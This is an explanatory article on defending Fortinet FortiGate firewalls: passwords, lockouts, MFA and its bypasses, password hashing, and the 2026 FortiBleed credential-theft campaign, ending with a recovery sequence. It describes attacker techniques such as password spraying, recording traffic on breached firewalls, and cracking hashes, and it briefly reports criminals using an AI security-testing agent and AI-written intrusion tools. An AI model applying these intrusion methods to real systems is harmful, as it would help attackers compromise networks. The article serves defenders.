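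Amazon's call for "complex" passwords conflicts with NIST's guidance only if "complex" means a mandatory mixture of characters, which NIST is right to reject. AWS didn't define the word. If it means hard to guess, a random 20-character password from a password manager satisfies both organizations. Length matters more for a firewall than for many other systems, because an attacker who steals the configuration file can test guesses against the password hashes on their own computers, where no lockout applies.

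AWS told owners to rotate (replace) VPN credentials, particularly where the management interface had been, or might have been, open to the internet, because an attacker was stealing configuration files. NIST has no objection to rotating credentials in response to a specific danger like this. In a statement to The Hacker News, Fortinet urged customers to rotate credentials regularly, which is harder to reconcile with NIST's advice.

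Fortinet's position has some merit. NIST's rule depends on evidence of compromise, and a small firm may never notice that someone has copied its configuration file. NIST requires the blocklist check only when someone sets or changes a password, so a password that leaks a month later stays in use unless somebody checks for it. A yearly change would at least limit how long an unnoticed leak remains useful.

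NIST is probably right about ordinary staff, who have to invent and remember their passwords. But a firewall has only a few administrator accounts, and if a password manager generates each replacement, scheduled changes take little effort and don't lead people to choose predictable passwords like "Autumn2026!". Unit 42's *Threat Brief* goes further and recommends software that changes such passwords automatically, on a schedule and after each use. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells such software. A small firm with one firewall can manage with a password manager and a calendar reminder.

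### Lockouts and rate limits

A lockout disables an account after too many wrong passwords, and a rate limit slows the guesses. Both work well against someone trying thousands of passwords on one account. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the system must disable the password, and lets agencies set a lower limit.

NIST chose the limit of 100 guesses partly by considering a six-digit code. If the code is random, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it within the limit. That risk is low for one account, but an attacker who made 100 guesses on each of 430,000 firewalls protected by such codes would get into about 43 of them. Real passwords are easier to guess because people don't choose them at random. NIST therefore wants the blocklist to be long enough to exclude the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit.

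Password spraying avoids lockouts by keeping the number of guesses on each account below the limit. Suppose that every firewall locks an account after five wrong passwords. An attacker who tries four on each of the 430,000 firewalls makes 1.72 million guesses without locking any account. Each firewall counts only its own failures, and four wrong passwords look like an administrator's ordinary mistakes. Lowering the limit to three would halve the attacker's guesses, but it would also lock administrators out more often. A password that isn't among the attacker's few guesses is a better defense against spraying.

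The FortiBleed attackers were much less restrained, but this often didn't hinder them. SpyCloud found that they had paired 3,639 credentials with 320,777 FortiGate addresses, for about 1.17 billion combinations. Individual addresses appear to have received tens of thousands of attempts without refusing connections. Some owners may have had no effective limit on login attempts, while others may have had short lockouts that expired before the next attempt. The attackers may also have spent many guesses on usernames that didn't exist, leaving no account to lock. According to SOCRadar, the attackers' login checker recorded lockouts separately from wrong passwords, so they could tell which accounts had locked.

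Blocking the address sending the guesses helps against a crude attacker. But SpyCloud found signs that this group rotated its attempts through a pool of intermediary addresses, and each new address has no history of failed guesses.

Strict lockouts can also let a stranger shut the owner out. If a firewall has only one administrator account and disables it until someone restores it by hand, anyone who can reach the login page can disable that account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. A temporary lockout does less harm because it ends on its own. Limiting management logins to known addresses also helps, because the firewall drops connections from anywhere else before they can trigger a lockout.

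Password spraying is easier to detect in a combined log from many devices. A contractor that manages 200 firewalls might find two failed logins on each in one night, too few to set off an alarm on any single device. The combined log would show 400 failures spread evenly across unrelated clients. Unit 42 recommends looking in particular for successful logins shortly after many failures. If one of the 200 firewalls also recorded a successful login that night, the contractor should call that client first.

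## Requiring a second factor at every login

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) can stop an attacker even after a password has leaked. The firewalls in Amazon's report required only a password, so an attacker could log in with one correct guess.

### Why a correct password fails

When an administrator sets up an authenticator app for an account, the phone and the firewall (or a login server it uses) each store the same random secret, called the seed. At each login, the firewall first checks the username and password. If they are correct, it prompts for a six-digit code, which the app calculates from the seed and the current time. The firewall does the same calculation and compares the results. The code usually changes every 30 seconds.

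An attacker with the stolen password still needs the current code. They can't calculate it without the seed, an old code no longer works, and a random guess has about a one in a million chance of being right. A second password would protect much less, because an attacker could guess or steal it the same way as the first.

Other kinds of second factor also stop someone who has only the password, but they differ in what else they stop.

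| Second factor | Does it stop a fake login page? | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | No | Someone who takes over the phone number or mailbox receives the codes |
| Code from an app or hardware token | No | Someone who copies the seed can calculate the codes |
| Push approval (a prompt on the phone) | No | The user may approve a login they didn't start |
| FIDO2 security key or passkey | Yes | Any weaker login method that the account still accepts |
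| Client certificate on the user's computer | Yes | Malware may copy the private key, unless special hardware protects it |

An attacker can defeat login codes with a fake login page. The user types in a password and code, and the page immediately passes both to the real site, which accepts them.

FIDO2, a standard for logging in with a security key or a phone, prevents this by giving the user nothing to type. The user's device holds a private key, and the real site holds the matching public key. At login the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is visiting. If the user is on a fake site, the signed address is wrong and the real site rejects the signature. A thief who copies the public key from the site can't use it to log in. A client certificate also relies on a private key. The key signs data from one connection, so an attacker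 can't reuse the signature on another.

### What FortiGates support and what they require

MFA is optional on a FortiGate. According to Fortinet's *Administrator account options*, owners turn it on separately for each administrator and can choose a FortiToken (Fortinet's app or hardware token), Fortinet's cloud login service, email or text message. Fortinet's *FortiOS 8.0.0 Best Practices* (2026) explains that FortiOS, the firewall's operating system, has enforced a password policy by default since version 7.6.5, but the guide only recommends MFA. An owner can therefore run the firewall with just a password that meets the policy.

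A Fortinet employee explained on the company's forum that FortiGate firewalls don't support FIDO2 security keys directly, but can hand VPN logins to a separate identity provider through SAML, a single sign-on standard (machine2389, 2024, *Ubikey With Fortigate*). The identity provider checks the key and sends the user's identity to the firewall. Fortinet sells two products that can do this. One is FortiAuthenticator, which added FIDO for SAML logins in version 6.4.0 (Fortinet, *FortiAuthenticator 6.4.0*), and the other is a cloud service (Fortinet, *Using passkeys*).

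Certificates are simpler for VPN users because the firewall can check them itself. The employee suggested storing them on the same hardware keys. According to Fortinet's *Change Log* (2025), the company added instructions in June 2025 for combining a certificate with a user login on IPsec VPNs, another type of VPN that FortiGates offer.

Handing logins to an identity provider also creates a new dependency. A second factor on the real administrator's account would not have stopped the attacks on FortiCloud single sign-on, because the attackers never had to log in to that account. Owners who adopt SAML to get security keys still need to keep the management interface off the internet.

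### Every account and every way in

Owners turn on MFA account by account, so a firewall can have it and still let an attacker in with only a password. If a firm protects five of its six administrator accounts, it removes less than five-sixths of the risk, because an attacker who tries stolen passwords on all six needs only the one for the unprotected account to work.

Administrators can configure a FortiGate through its web page or by typing commands over SSH, an encrypted remote connection. Single sign-on administrators log in through the web page, so a security key checked by the identity provider protects only that route. If a local account still accepts a password over SSH, an attacker with that password can bypass the identity provider. Fortinet's *Administrator access hardening* describes a setting that bars an administrator from particular login routes, including the web page and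 SSH. Owners can use it to close any route an account doesn't need, and can add a FortiToken as a second factor on local accounts that must keep remote access.

Fortinet sensibly recommends creating a second administrator account before turning on MFA, in case the first stops working. Otherwise, a lost phone could lock out the only administrator. But if this emergency account needs only a password and works from anywhere, it undoes the protection on the first. A good arrangement is to block every remote route to the emergency account, so that it works only through a cable plugged into the firewall's console port, and to keep its long random password in a safe. A firm with nobody on site could instead keep a spare hardware token in the safe.

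FortiOS can also block local administrator logins unless the remote login server is down. Fortinet documents this setting for firms that normally check administrators centrally. Local accounts still work during an outage, so they need strong passwords and, where possible, a second factor.

VPN accounts also need a second factor, including those of former staff, suppliers and anyone the owner exempted because they complained about the codes. Programs can't read a code from a phone, so automated accounts need other protections. Fortinet recommends certificates for scripts that connect over SSH, and owners can limit the addresses from which an automated account may connect. The account that the firewall uses to look up users in the directory has no reason to use the VPN, so owners should block it there.

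A FortiToken can be registered to only one FortiGate at a time, so a contractor with ten technicians who each manage 40 clients' firewalls would need 400 tokens. Sharing one account on each firewall would require fewer tokens, but Fortinet advises against it because nobody can then tell who did what. A central login server lets each technician use one token for every firewall, but the contractor then has to protect that server too.

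### How much MFA reduces the risk

The best measurements come from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which studied business accounts in Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's cloud login service, between April and September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones attackers had compromised. The researchers then estimated the number of compromises among all accounts.

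The paper estimates that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. It also emphasises that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most accounts aren't broken into in a given five months, and about 99% of those without MFA stayed secure too.

The 99.22% figure depends heavily on the scaling method, which epidemiologists use to estimate underreported cases. It divides the number of known cases by the share of all cases that researchers estimate they have found. The specialists confirmed 1,525 compromises with MFA and 15,195 without, a ratio of about one to ten. But the researchers estimated that these were 2.2% to 3.0% of all compromises with MFA, and only about 0.2% of those without. If the specialists had found an equal share in each group, the paper's figures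 would still imply a large reduction, of about 91%. Organisations that require MFA are also likely to be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit.

A second test in the paper avoids both problems and is closer to the situation of a firewall owner whose password has leaked. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's authenticator app just under 1%, whether it used codes or push approvals, so the choice between them matters far less than having either. The paper's description of text messages as "40.8% less effective" compares these failure rates, not the shares of attacks stopped. The breakdown doesn't cover FIDO2 keys.

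How well a second factor works depends on the kind of attack. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. The attacker in Amazon's report got in by automated guessing, the easiest of the three to stop.

Newer figures add less evidence about MFA than they seem to. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) puts the reduction at over 99% even for people whose passwords have leaked, but it appears to rely on Meyer and colleagues. Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that eSentire, a company that responds to break-ins, saw four times as many account compromise attacks in 2025 as in 2024. That increase is a good reason to worry about stolen logins, but it can't show how well MFA works without a count of the attacks that MFA stopped.

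If the failure rate for leaked passwords applied to firewalls, MFA on the 600 devices in Amazon's report would have left about nine open. That rate may not apply, for several reasons. Microsoft checks where a login comes from, the reputation of the device and address, and the time since the last login, and asks for more proof when something looks wrong. A firewall that checks only the password and code lacks these safeguards. Microsoft can also fix a flaw in its login service for everyone at once, while each firewall's owner has to install the patch. And a firewall may store both the passwords and the seeds that generate the codes, so a single theft can expose both factors.

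All three differences suggest that MFA fails more often on firewalls than in Microsoft's cloud, at least against skilled attackers. They matter less against someone who has only guessed a password. Amazon's attacker usually moved on when easy methods failed, so MFA on every account would probably have kept the attacker out of nearly all of these firewalls.

### When attackers got past the second factor

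#### The FortiOS flaw from 2020

CVE-2020-12812, the old flaw that many exposed Fortinet firewalls still have, affected some VPN users whose passwords the firewall checked against a company directory. Because the firewall and the directory matched usernames by different rules, the firewall could fail to recognise a user whose account required a second factor and log them in once the directory approved their password. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Fortinet had seen "recent abuse" of the flaw in December 2025, more than five years after the company disclosed it. GCVE (2020), a public catalogue of software flaws, has marked it as exploited since November 2021.

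The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity score of 5.2 out of 10, while ThaiCERT gives it 9.8. The lower score seems fair if the attacker has no password, because the flaw is then useless to them. The higher score is closer for an owner who relied on MFA because passwords might already have leaked.

The first remedy is to update FortiOS, since Fortinet fixed the flaw in 2020. The UAE Cyber Security Council also told organisations to apply a setting that makes the firewall match usernames consistently, review how logins pass to the directory, and treat any successful bypass as a security incident. The flaw allowed logins through a second path to the VPN that required only a password, so owners should check which directory groups can use the VPN and remove any they don't need. A code prompt during an ordinary login doesn't prove that every path requires a code.

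#### The SonicWall intrusions

In 2025 the ransomware group Akira logged in to many VPNs on SonicWall firewalls, including through accounts that required one-time codes. According to the security company Arctic Wolf's *September 2025 Update on Aggressive Ongoing Akira Ransomware Campaign* (2025), the attackers probably used credentials stolen through CVE-2024-40766, a SonicWall flaw from 2024. The logins worked even on firewalls whose owners had since installed the patch. Arctic Wolf found that attackers went from login to encrypting the victim's files in under four hours in dozens of cases, and in as little as 55 minutes.

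Security Affairs' *Akira Ransomware bypasses MFA on SonicWall VPNs* reports that more than half of the intrusions involved accounts with one-time codes. To work out how often the codes failed, we would also need to know how many of the accounts that attackers tried had codes. If 90% did, for example, a figure of just over half would mean that the codes had stopped many of the attempts. But the figure is too high to be explained by a few careless users giving their codes away.

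Arctic Wolf could not explain how the attackers passed the second check. Infosecurity Magazine's *SonicWall SSL VPN Attacks Escalate, Bypassing MFA* reports that, in the cases it examined, Arctic Wolf ruled out the use of recovery codes, which people keep in case they lose a phone. TechRadar's *SonicWall VPN accounts breached by Akira ransomware* reports that researchers suspected the attackers had stolen the seeds. Someone with a seed can calculate valid codes indefinitely, even after the password is changed. Field Effect's *Akira ransomware campaign against SonicWall* (2025) describes another method, in which attackers used a badly configured user portal to set up MFA afresh on accounts they had already compromised. Attackers may have used both methods, on different victims.

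Owners can guard against both without knowing which was more common. After a suspected theft from the firewall, they should replace the seeds as well as the passwords, as Arctic Wolf advised. Setting up a new token should require the existing token or an administrator who knows the user. Strangers on the internet shouldn't be able to reach the setup page. Arctic Wolf also saw logins with directory synchronisation accounts, which were never meant to have VPN access.

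FortiGate owners have a similar reason to protect the seeds. Fortinet's *Insertion of Sensitive 2FA Information in logs and debug command* warns that some FortiOS versions could reveal MFA information to someone with read-only access. Nothing links this flaw to the attacks in Amazon's report, but the attackers took one victim's configuration through a read-only account. Version 7.6.4 fixes the flaw, and owners of older release lines, such as 7.4, have to move to one that has the fix.

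#### Stolen sessions

After a login, a website gives the browser a session token, often stored as a cookie, so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can use it to appear already logged in without entering a password or a second factor, so a FIDO2 key can't help at that point.

Field Effect reports that the FortiBleed attackers collected such tokens, along with password hashes, by switching on traffic recording on firewalls they controlled. Many of the tokens presumably belonged to other systems on the network. CISA told FortiBleed victims to end the firewall's own sessions, which is necessary but may not cancel the tokens for other systems. Owners should also end sessions on other systems whose logins passed through the firewall.

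Logging out idle administrators quickly limits the damage from a stolen session. Fortinet recommends a timeout of less than ten minutes, though an attacker may keep the session alive by continuing to use it. Restricting management access by IP address helps more, because the firewall drops connections from unapproved addresses even if the attacker has a stolen administrator session.

### Amazon's MFA and CISA's phishing-resistant MFA

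Amazon told owners to require MFA for all administrative and VPN access but didn't specify a type. In June 2026 CISA asked for phishing-resistant MFA, such as FIDO2 keys or certificates, on all remote access and administrator accounts. The FBI and the Secret Service made the same request in October, as Muncaster reported in *FBI and Secret Service Warn of FortiBleed Lockout Threat* (2026).

The stricter version adds very little against password guessing, because someone who guesses a password from a list has no contact with the user and can't trick them into revealing a code. Push approvals are a partial exception, because a correct guess sends the user a prompt that they might approve by mistake. Apps that make the user enter a number from the login screen reduce this risk. Bitdefender (2026) notes that Fortinet blamed FortiBleed on reused credentials and guessing against devices without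 strong passwords and MFA. Fortinet has an interest in blaming its customers' settings, but if it is even mostly right, ordinary codes would have stopped many of those logins.

CISA's version is better against fake login pages, and it also protects against stolen seeds, which may matter more for firewalls after the SonicWall intrusions. A thief who copies everything the firewall stores about a FIDO2 key or a user's certificate still can't log in with it. Spence Hutchinson of eSentire told Assured Intelligence that stolen VPN credentials let attackers "bring their own unmonitored device inside the firewall". If the VPN also requires a certificate that the organisation installs only on its own computers, stolen credentials alone won't let an attacker do this.

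A FortiGate owner with no MFA should turn on FortiToken codes for every account now, since they need no new identity provider and stop the kind of attack Amazon reported. Certificates for VPN users and security keys for administrators are worth adding afterwards, starting with the accounts that can do the most damage. Once the new method works on an account, the owner should switch off text messages and other weaker methods there, because an attacker can claim to have lost the key and choose one of those instead.

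## Stolen passwords that keep working after a patch

Installing Fortinet's January 2026 fix for single sign-on stopped attackers from getting in that way. But the attackers still had the configuration files they had downloaded, and any password they could extract from one kept working until someone changed it.

### Which passwords a thief can recover

A FortiGate keeps its settings in one configuration file, which the owner can back up and load onto a replacement device. The replacement has to work exactly as the old firewall did, so the file contains every secret the firewall needs. How easily a thief can read a secret depends on what the firewall uses it for.

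The firewall only has to check an administrator's password, so it stores a hash of the password. At each login, it hashes what the administrator typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Nobody can reverse the calculation to get the password.

The firewall has to use some other secrets itself. It logs in to the company directory to look up users, and it may share a secret with a branch office's firewall to keep a permanent VPN link open. It can't store these secrets as hashes because it needs the originals, so it encrypts them, and anyone who has the encryption key can decrypt them.

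AWS reported that a thief can recover VPN users' passwords from the file, although the firewall could in principle hash them too. It probably keeps them recoverable because some login methods don't work with a hash. Fortinet documents this trade-off for FortiAuthenticator, its separate login server, where switching ordinary users to hashed storage causes any login request that needs the original password to fail.

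Encryption protects a password only while the key is secret, and the firewall must store the key so that it can restart unattended. CVE-2019-6693, the flaw that probably helped the attacker at the industrial gas company, was a fixed key that Fortinet built into its software. An attacker who has the key can decrypt a random 30-character password as quickly as "Summer2026!", so password strength makes no difference.

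Owners can also put a password on the whole backup file. Rapid7's *Fortinet FortiOS* (2024) lists a flaw in older versions that could let someone with full administrator rights decrypt such a file. That person can usually read the settings on the firewall anyway, so the backup password mostly protects copies kept elsewhere, such as on a file server or in a contractor's email. Those copies are easy to forget, and an old one is still dangerous if the passwords in it haven't changed.

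### Fast and slow hashes

A thief who has a password hash can guess a password, hash the guess and check whether it matches the stolen hash. No lockout stops repeated guesses, so the thief is limited mainly by how long each guess takes.

FortiOS used to hash administrators' passwords with SHA-256, which is designed to be fast and so lets a thief who has the hashes test guesses quickly. According to Fortinet's *Enhanced administrator password security*, newer versions use PBKDF2 with random salts. PBKDF2 deliberately slows hashing by repeating a calculation many times for each password. A salt is a random value that the firewall adds before hashing, so two administrators with the same password have different hashes and a thief has to attack each one separately.

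Fortinet warns owners in a support article that checking an administrator's password takes more computing after the change. The firewall does this extra computing only once per login, so an administrator may notice a short delay, but the thief has to do it for every guess.

A hypothetical password of eight random lower-case letters and digits has 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values. A thief who can test ten billion guesses a second against a fast hash would try them all in a little under five minutes. If a slow hash makes each guess take 100,000 times as long, the same search would take about eleven months. On average, the thief would find the password halfway through the search.

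| Password | Fast hash, ten billion guesses a second | Slow hash, 100,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| One of the million most common | Less than a second | 10 seconds |
| 8 random lower-case letters and digits | Just under 5 minutes | About 11 months |
| 15 random lower-case letters and digits | About 700,000 years | About 70 billion years |

The speeds are round numbers, and I/O, hardware and the exact settings would change them. But the slow hash clearly matters most for passwords of middling strength, because attackers can guess a common password anyway and a long random one hardly needs the extra protection.

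Attackers can also crack passwords faster by using more hardware. ITPro's *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices* quotes Hudson Rock's finding that the FortiBleed attackers used 45 graphics processors. If one processor would take eleven months to make the guesses in the example, 45 would take about a week. An owner who has lost a configuration file should use the delay from a slow hash to change the password.

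### What an upgrade leaves behind

Fortinet introduced PBKDF2 hashing for administrator passwords in FortiOS versions 7.2.11, 7.4.8 and 7.6.1. Some owners have reported, and Fortinet's documentation confirms, that the old SHA-256 hash survives the upgrade until the administrator next logs in. The firewall doesn't store the password itself, so it can't calculate the new hash until the administrator types the password. An account that nobody uses keeps its old hash indefinitely.

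Logging in isn't enough either, as a Fortinet employee explains in a support article, satoh (2025), *Enforcing PBKDF2 as hash function for administrator accounts*. By default, the firewall keeps the old SHA-256 hash in a field called "old-password" so that the owner can go back to an earlier version of FortiOS. Administrators don't see this field in the firewall's settings, but it appears in a backup taken by a top-level administrator. A thief with that backup can attack the fast SHA-256 hash instead of the slow PBKDF2 one.

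On 18 June 2026, the day CISA published its FortiBleed bulletin, a reader pointed out under the article that logging in after the upgrade therefore wouldn't help. Another Fortinet employee replied that owners also have to turn on a setting called login-lockout-upon-weaker-encryption in newer versions and login-lockout-upon-downgrade in older ones. Fortinet explains elsewhere that the firewall then removes each administrator's old hash only when that administrator next logs in. So the owner has to upgrade, turn on the setting, and then get every administrator to log in again. If nobody logs in to an account, the owner should delete it or at least change its password.

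The setting can lock administrators out if the owner moves to a version that doesn't support PBKDF2, because the old hashes are gone. This can happen by accident. Fortinet's *Admin Access Lockout Risk when upgrading or downgrading* gives the example of a move from 7.2.11 to 7.4.7, which looks like an upgrade but loses support for the new hashes. The owner should go to 7.4.8 or later instead.

All of this protects against future thefts, but a copy that a thief already has still contains the SHA-256 hash, and only a new password makes that copy useless.

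### How FortiBleed worked

The FortiBleed attackers collected a very large number of working firewall passwords and used them to steal more. Security researcher Volodymyr Diachenko discovered the operation in June 2026, when he found an open directory on one of the attackers' servers. SOCRadar then traced the operation to more than 250 other servers. As in Amazon's case, investigators learned most of what they know because the attackers left their own files unprotected.

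According to Arctic Wolf, the attackers guessed passwords, tried stolen ones, and extracted configuration files and cracked the hashes in them. They mainly targeted Fortinet firewalls, but SOCRadar also found lists of login pages for Sophos and Citrix products. The earliest of these lists, from late February, may belong to a previous campaign by the same people.

From 19 May the attackers used breached firewalls to record other people's logins. They logged in as an administrator and turned on a FortiOS troubleshooting feature that copies passing traffic. The feature is built into the firewall, so they did not need to install malware that a scanner might find. Their software searched 24 kinds of traffic for logins and ran only between 07:00 and 18:00 Moscow time. SOCRadar thinks the attackers chose these hours partly to catch people at work and partly to avoid raising alarms at night, though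 these may also have been the operators' waking hours.

Recorded traffic can also expose passwords that aren't stored on the firewall. If an employee's mail program sends its password unencrypted through the firewall, the attackers can read it in the recording. Windows logins usually send a value calculated from the password, so the attackers have to recover the password by guessing. In either case, the employee may never have used the VPN and may not appear in the firewall's configuration file.

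SOCRadar counted 659 rounds of collection between 31 May and 15 June and put the total at more than 110 million credentials. About 89 million of these were login tokens for MySQL, a database program, and 14.8 million were records from RADIUS, a system that many networks use to check logins. Programs log in to databases repeatedly, so there were probably far fewer than 110 million different passwords.

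Cracking also yielded few passwords for the number of hashes collected. The attackers had about 130,000 hashes from Kerberos, the protocol that Active Directory uses for logins. A cracking run that finished on 15 June recovered 172 passwords, or about one for every 750 hashes if the run covered them all. But an attacker may need only one working password per victim. On 15 June, the attackers also copied backup data from a defence contractor in a NATO-aligned country.

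The attackers ranked their victims by revenue and sold access to some of them. According to Help Net Security's *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls*, the FBI and the Secret Service said on 6 October that the buyers included affiliates of the INC/Lynx and Payload ransomware groups. An affiliate uses a group's ransomware to attack victims and shares the proceeds with the group. ITPro's *‘The risk to every organization has increased exponentially’* repeats reports that credentials from the UK Foreign Office were on sale for up to £40,000.

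Some of the thieves may also have been buyers of the stolen access. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) describes a computer whose user, known as TOXMAN, logged in to the management pages of both INC and Lynx. The same computer had an open connection to one of FortiBleed's main servers. SOCRadar also found a spreadsheet in which more than 20 members of the two groups divided up FortiGate targets. It had first thought that one person might be running FortiBleed. *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers sold some access and used some themselves, which fits both explanations.

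### Counting the victims

News reports have given very different numbers for FortiBleed, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 430,000 | FortiGate firewalls that the attackers targeted | SOCRadar |
| 86,644 | Devices that the attackers compromised, in 194 countries | SOCRadar |
| About 74,000 | Devices with leaked credentials, as of June | CISA |
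| More than 19,000 | Devices whose traffic the attackers were recording in mid-June | SOCRadar |
| At least 12 | Organisations whose systems the attackers encrypted with ransomware | Greig |

The number of compromised devices is uncertain. SecurityWeek describes the attackers' database as more than 86,000 working credentials, and one firewall can have several. Cal-CSIC's *CSIC Cyber Advisory FortiBleed Firewall Active Breaching Campaign*, from California's state cybersecurity centre, matches the 86,644 devices to about 80,000 internet addresses, so the number of firewalls may be a little lower than 86,644. The number with recorded traffic is also uncertain. RH-ISAC's *FortiBleed Credential Theft Campaign Attributed to INC and Lynx Ransomware Groups* estimates that the attackers' recording tool was on about 12,000 devices.

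ITPro quotes Beaumont's estimate that the leak covered roughly half of Fortinet firewalls facing the internet. This is hard to reconcile with SOCRadar's count of 430,000 targets, since 74,000 is only about 17% of that. Beaumont relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which may have missed many firewalls. The attackers' list may also have contained dead or repeated addresses. Nobody has settled which figure is closer to the truth, so "half" is best left out of any estimate of risk.

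The number of ransomware victims is a minimum because it comes from the records of INC and Lynx members, who had worked on only a fraction of the compromised devices. SecurityWeek reports that they scanned roughly 11,250 FortiGate portals, gained administrator access on 409 targets, and gained domain administrator rights on 354. If the 354 are among the 409, the attackers went from the firewall to control of the internal network in almost nine out of ten cases.

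The owner of an average breached firewall faced better odds than that, because the attackers picked the targets they thought worth pursuing. Beaumont's estimate of about a thousand compromised internal networks is probably a better guide to what had happened by June, though the number may have risen since. In *FortiBleed remains active campaign, can lock out users* (Starks, 2026), Ensar Seker, SOCRadar's chief information security officer, says the numbers are hard to compare over time but indicate a broader campaign than the company first understood.

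### Where Fortinet and the researchers disagree

Fortinet blames FortiBleed on weak passwords, missing MFA and credentials stolen in earlier break-ins. It told ITPro that organisations that regularly change their credentials and use MFA face minimal risk.

Beaumont, who had logs from victims, wrote that this was untrue or at least incomplete. Hudson Rock also objected, because the attackers were intercepting logins and cracking them.

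Fortinet seems largely right about how the attackers first got in. SOCRadar found no single software flaw behind the campaign and saw the attackers guess passwords on a huge scale. But Fortinet's account leaves out what happened after they got in. The recordings from May and June contained fresh logins, so the attackers can't have relied only on data from earlier incidents.

The long passwords in the leak are another problem for Fortinet's explanation. *'FortiBleed' leak exposes credentials for nearly 74,000 firewalls*, from UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, also mentions them. Guessing can't account for the random ones, even against a SHA-256 hash. The attackers could have recorded them in plain text, decrypted them from a configuration file, or stolen them with malware on an administrator's computer.

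Fortinet's reassurance about good practice is therefore too strong. An owner who changed every password after the January break-ins and required MFA everywhere was much safer than one who did neither. But if an intruder had already added an account, changing the other passwords would have left that account in place, and the intruder could have recorded the new passwords.

The U.S. Coast Guard and FBI's *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), a 4 September alert to ports and shipping, gives a third account. It describes state-backed attackers exploiting flaws in FortiGates and calls the trend FortiBleed, whereas CISA's June bulletin describes compromised credentials. State-backed groups may well be exploiting Fortinet flaws, but the alert probably applies the name FortiBleed to more than one campaign. A patch fixes a flaw but not a stolen password, so it is safest for owners to install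 patches and change passwords.

### What AI contributed

SOCRadar says in its first long report that CyberStrike, an open-source AI agent for testing security, may have assisted parts of the operation. The attackers installed it automatically on their host server and on seven virtual machines, and their software printed its name at the top of summaries of stolen credentials. This shows that they had the agent and intended to use it, but not which tasks the AI performed, since a programmer can put any name at the top of a summary.

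The campaign's central tasks were guessing passwords, recording traffic and cracking hashes, all of which ordinary software could do long before generative AI. SOCRadar noted that the attackers still relied on manual work and many separate tools. eSecurity Planet's *FortiBleed Turns FortiGate Access Into Enterprise Credential Theft* describes Arctic Wolf's analysis of the "CyberStrike Harvester", a tool that extracts, cracks and checks credentials automatically, but such automation doesn't require a language model.

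The evidence about TOXMAN is stronger. SOCRadar found that this operator used AI to write tools, help with intrusions and look for unknown flaws in other companies' software. SOCRadar was still investigating, but thought TOXMAN had very likely already found and exploited one in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program. So at least one person close to FortiBleed made heavy use of AI, though we don't know how much of the password theft depended on it.

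CyberStrike and CyberStrikeAI are different AI platforms for security testing, and their similar names are not evidence that their users are connected. No one has shown that the attacker in Amazon's report was behind FortiBleed. Both operations involved Russian speakers who broke into FortiGates with weak passwords in early 2026, but many criminals target exposed firewalls like these. Amazon also described one person or a very small group, while SOCRadar found a team of more than 20 behind FortiBleed.

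### Recovering in the right order

CISA published its advice on 18 June, and the FBI and the Secret Service added theirs on 6 October. All three agencies tell owners to end sessions, reset credentials, check for unauthorised accounts and use PBKDF2, but the two sets of advice list these steps in different orders. The order matters because an attacker who still has access can undo the owner's work.

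A sensible sequence for a firewall that attackers may have entered is:

1. Make sure a known administrator account still works, save the logs and a copy of the configuration, and block management access from the internet.
2. End every administrator and VPN session.
3. Reset the firewall's administrator passwords, and remove any account that nobody can explain.
4. Reset every other credential that the firewall stored or that passed through it.
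5. Upgrade FortiOS, turn on the setting that deletes old hashes, and have every administrator log in.
6. Check again that the right people can log in and that nobody else can.

CISA's bulletin begins with sessions and passwords and puts management access last. The October steps, as Muncaster lists them, begin with isolating compromised machines and restrict management access before dealing with passwords. The October order is better. If the owner ends an attacker's session while the login page is open and the old password still works, the attacker can log in again. Changing the password without ending the session leaves the attacker logged in. An attacker with an administrator session could also create a new account while the owner is securing the old ones.

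Owners need to remove unknown accounts before the wider round of password resets. If an owner asks 150 employees to choose new passwords on Monday and finds an intruder's administrator account on Thursday, the intruder has had three days to record the new passwords as people used them. The employees will then have to change their passwords again, and they will be less willing to do it.

The wider resets need to cover more than the Fortinet VPN and administrator passwords listed in CISA's bulletin. The owner also has to change the directory lookup account's password and the shared secrets for links to other offices. If the attackers recorded traffic, passwords for email, databases and Active Directory need changing too. Changing all of these in a day is a lot of work for a small firm, and about two-thirds of the victims whose size SOCRadar could establish had no more than 200 employees. Passwords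 for domain administrators and for the backup and database service accounts should come first, because they give access to the most systems.

The hash upgrade can usually wait until after the resets, because attackers may already be using the stolen passwords. But if a firewall has a known flaw that attackers can exploit, the owner should update it before reconnecting it to the internet. Administrators have to log in again after the upgrade, because the passwords they chose in step 3 may still be stored as SHA-256 hashes until they do.

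The attackers' own spreadsheet offers some evidence that resets work. SOCRadar translated the labels in the spreadsheet, which INC and Lynx used, and found one that means "credentials changed" and another that marks invalid credentials. SOCRadar doesn't say how many targets had either label, but the attackers evidently lost access to enough firewalls this way to create a label for it.

Owners shouldn't wait for proof of a break-in. Shadowserver's *FortiBleed Additional Dataset Special Report* (2026) covered compromised devices that were missing from its first list, so a firewall that is absent from one list may still be compromised. Beaumont advised affected organisations to assume compromise, because nobody knew how long the credentials had been circulating. The security consultant John Strand told Muncaster that he worried less about attackers who announce themselves than about those who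 stay quietly inside a network. Such an intruder gives the owner no reason to start the sequence.

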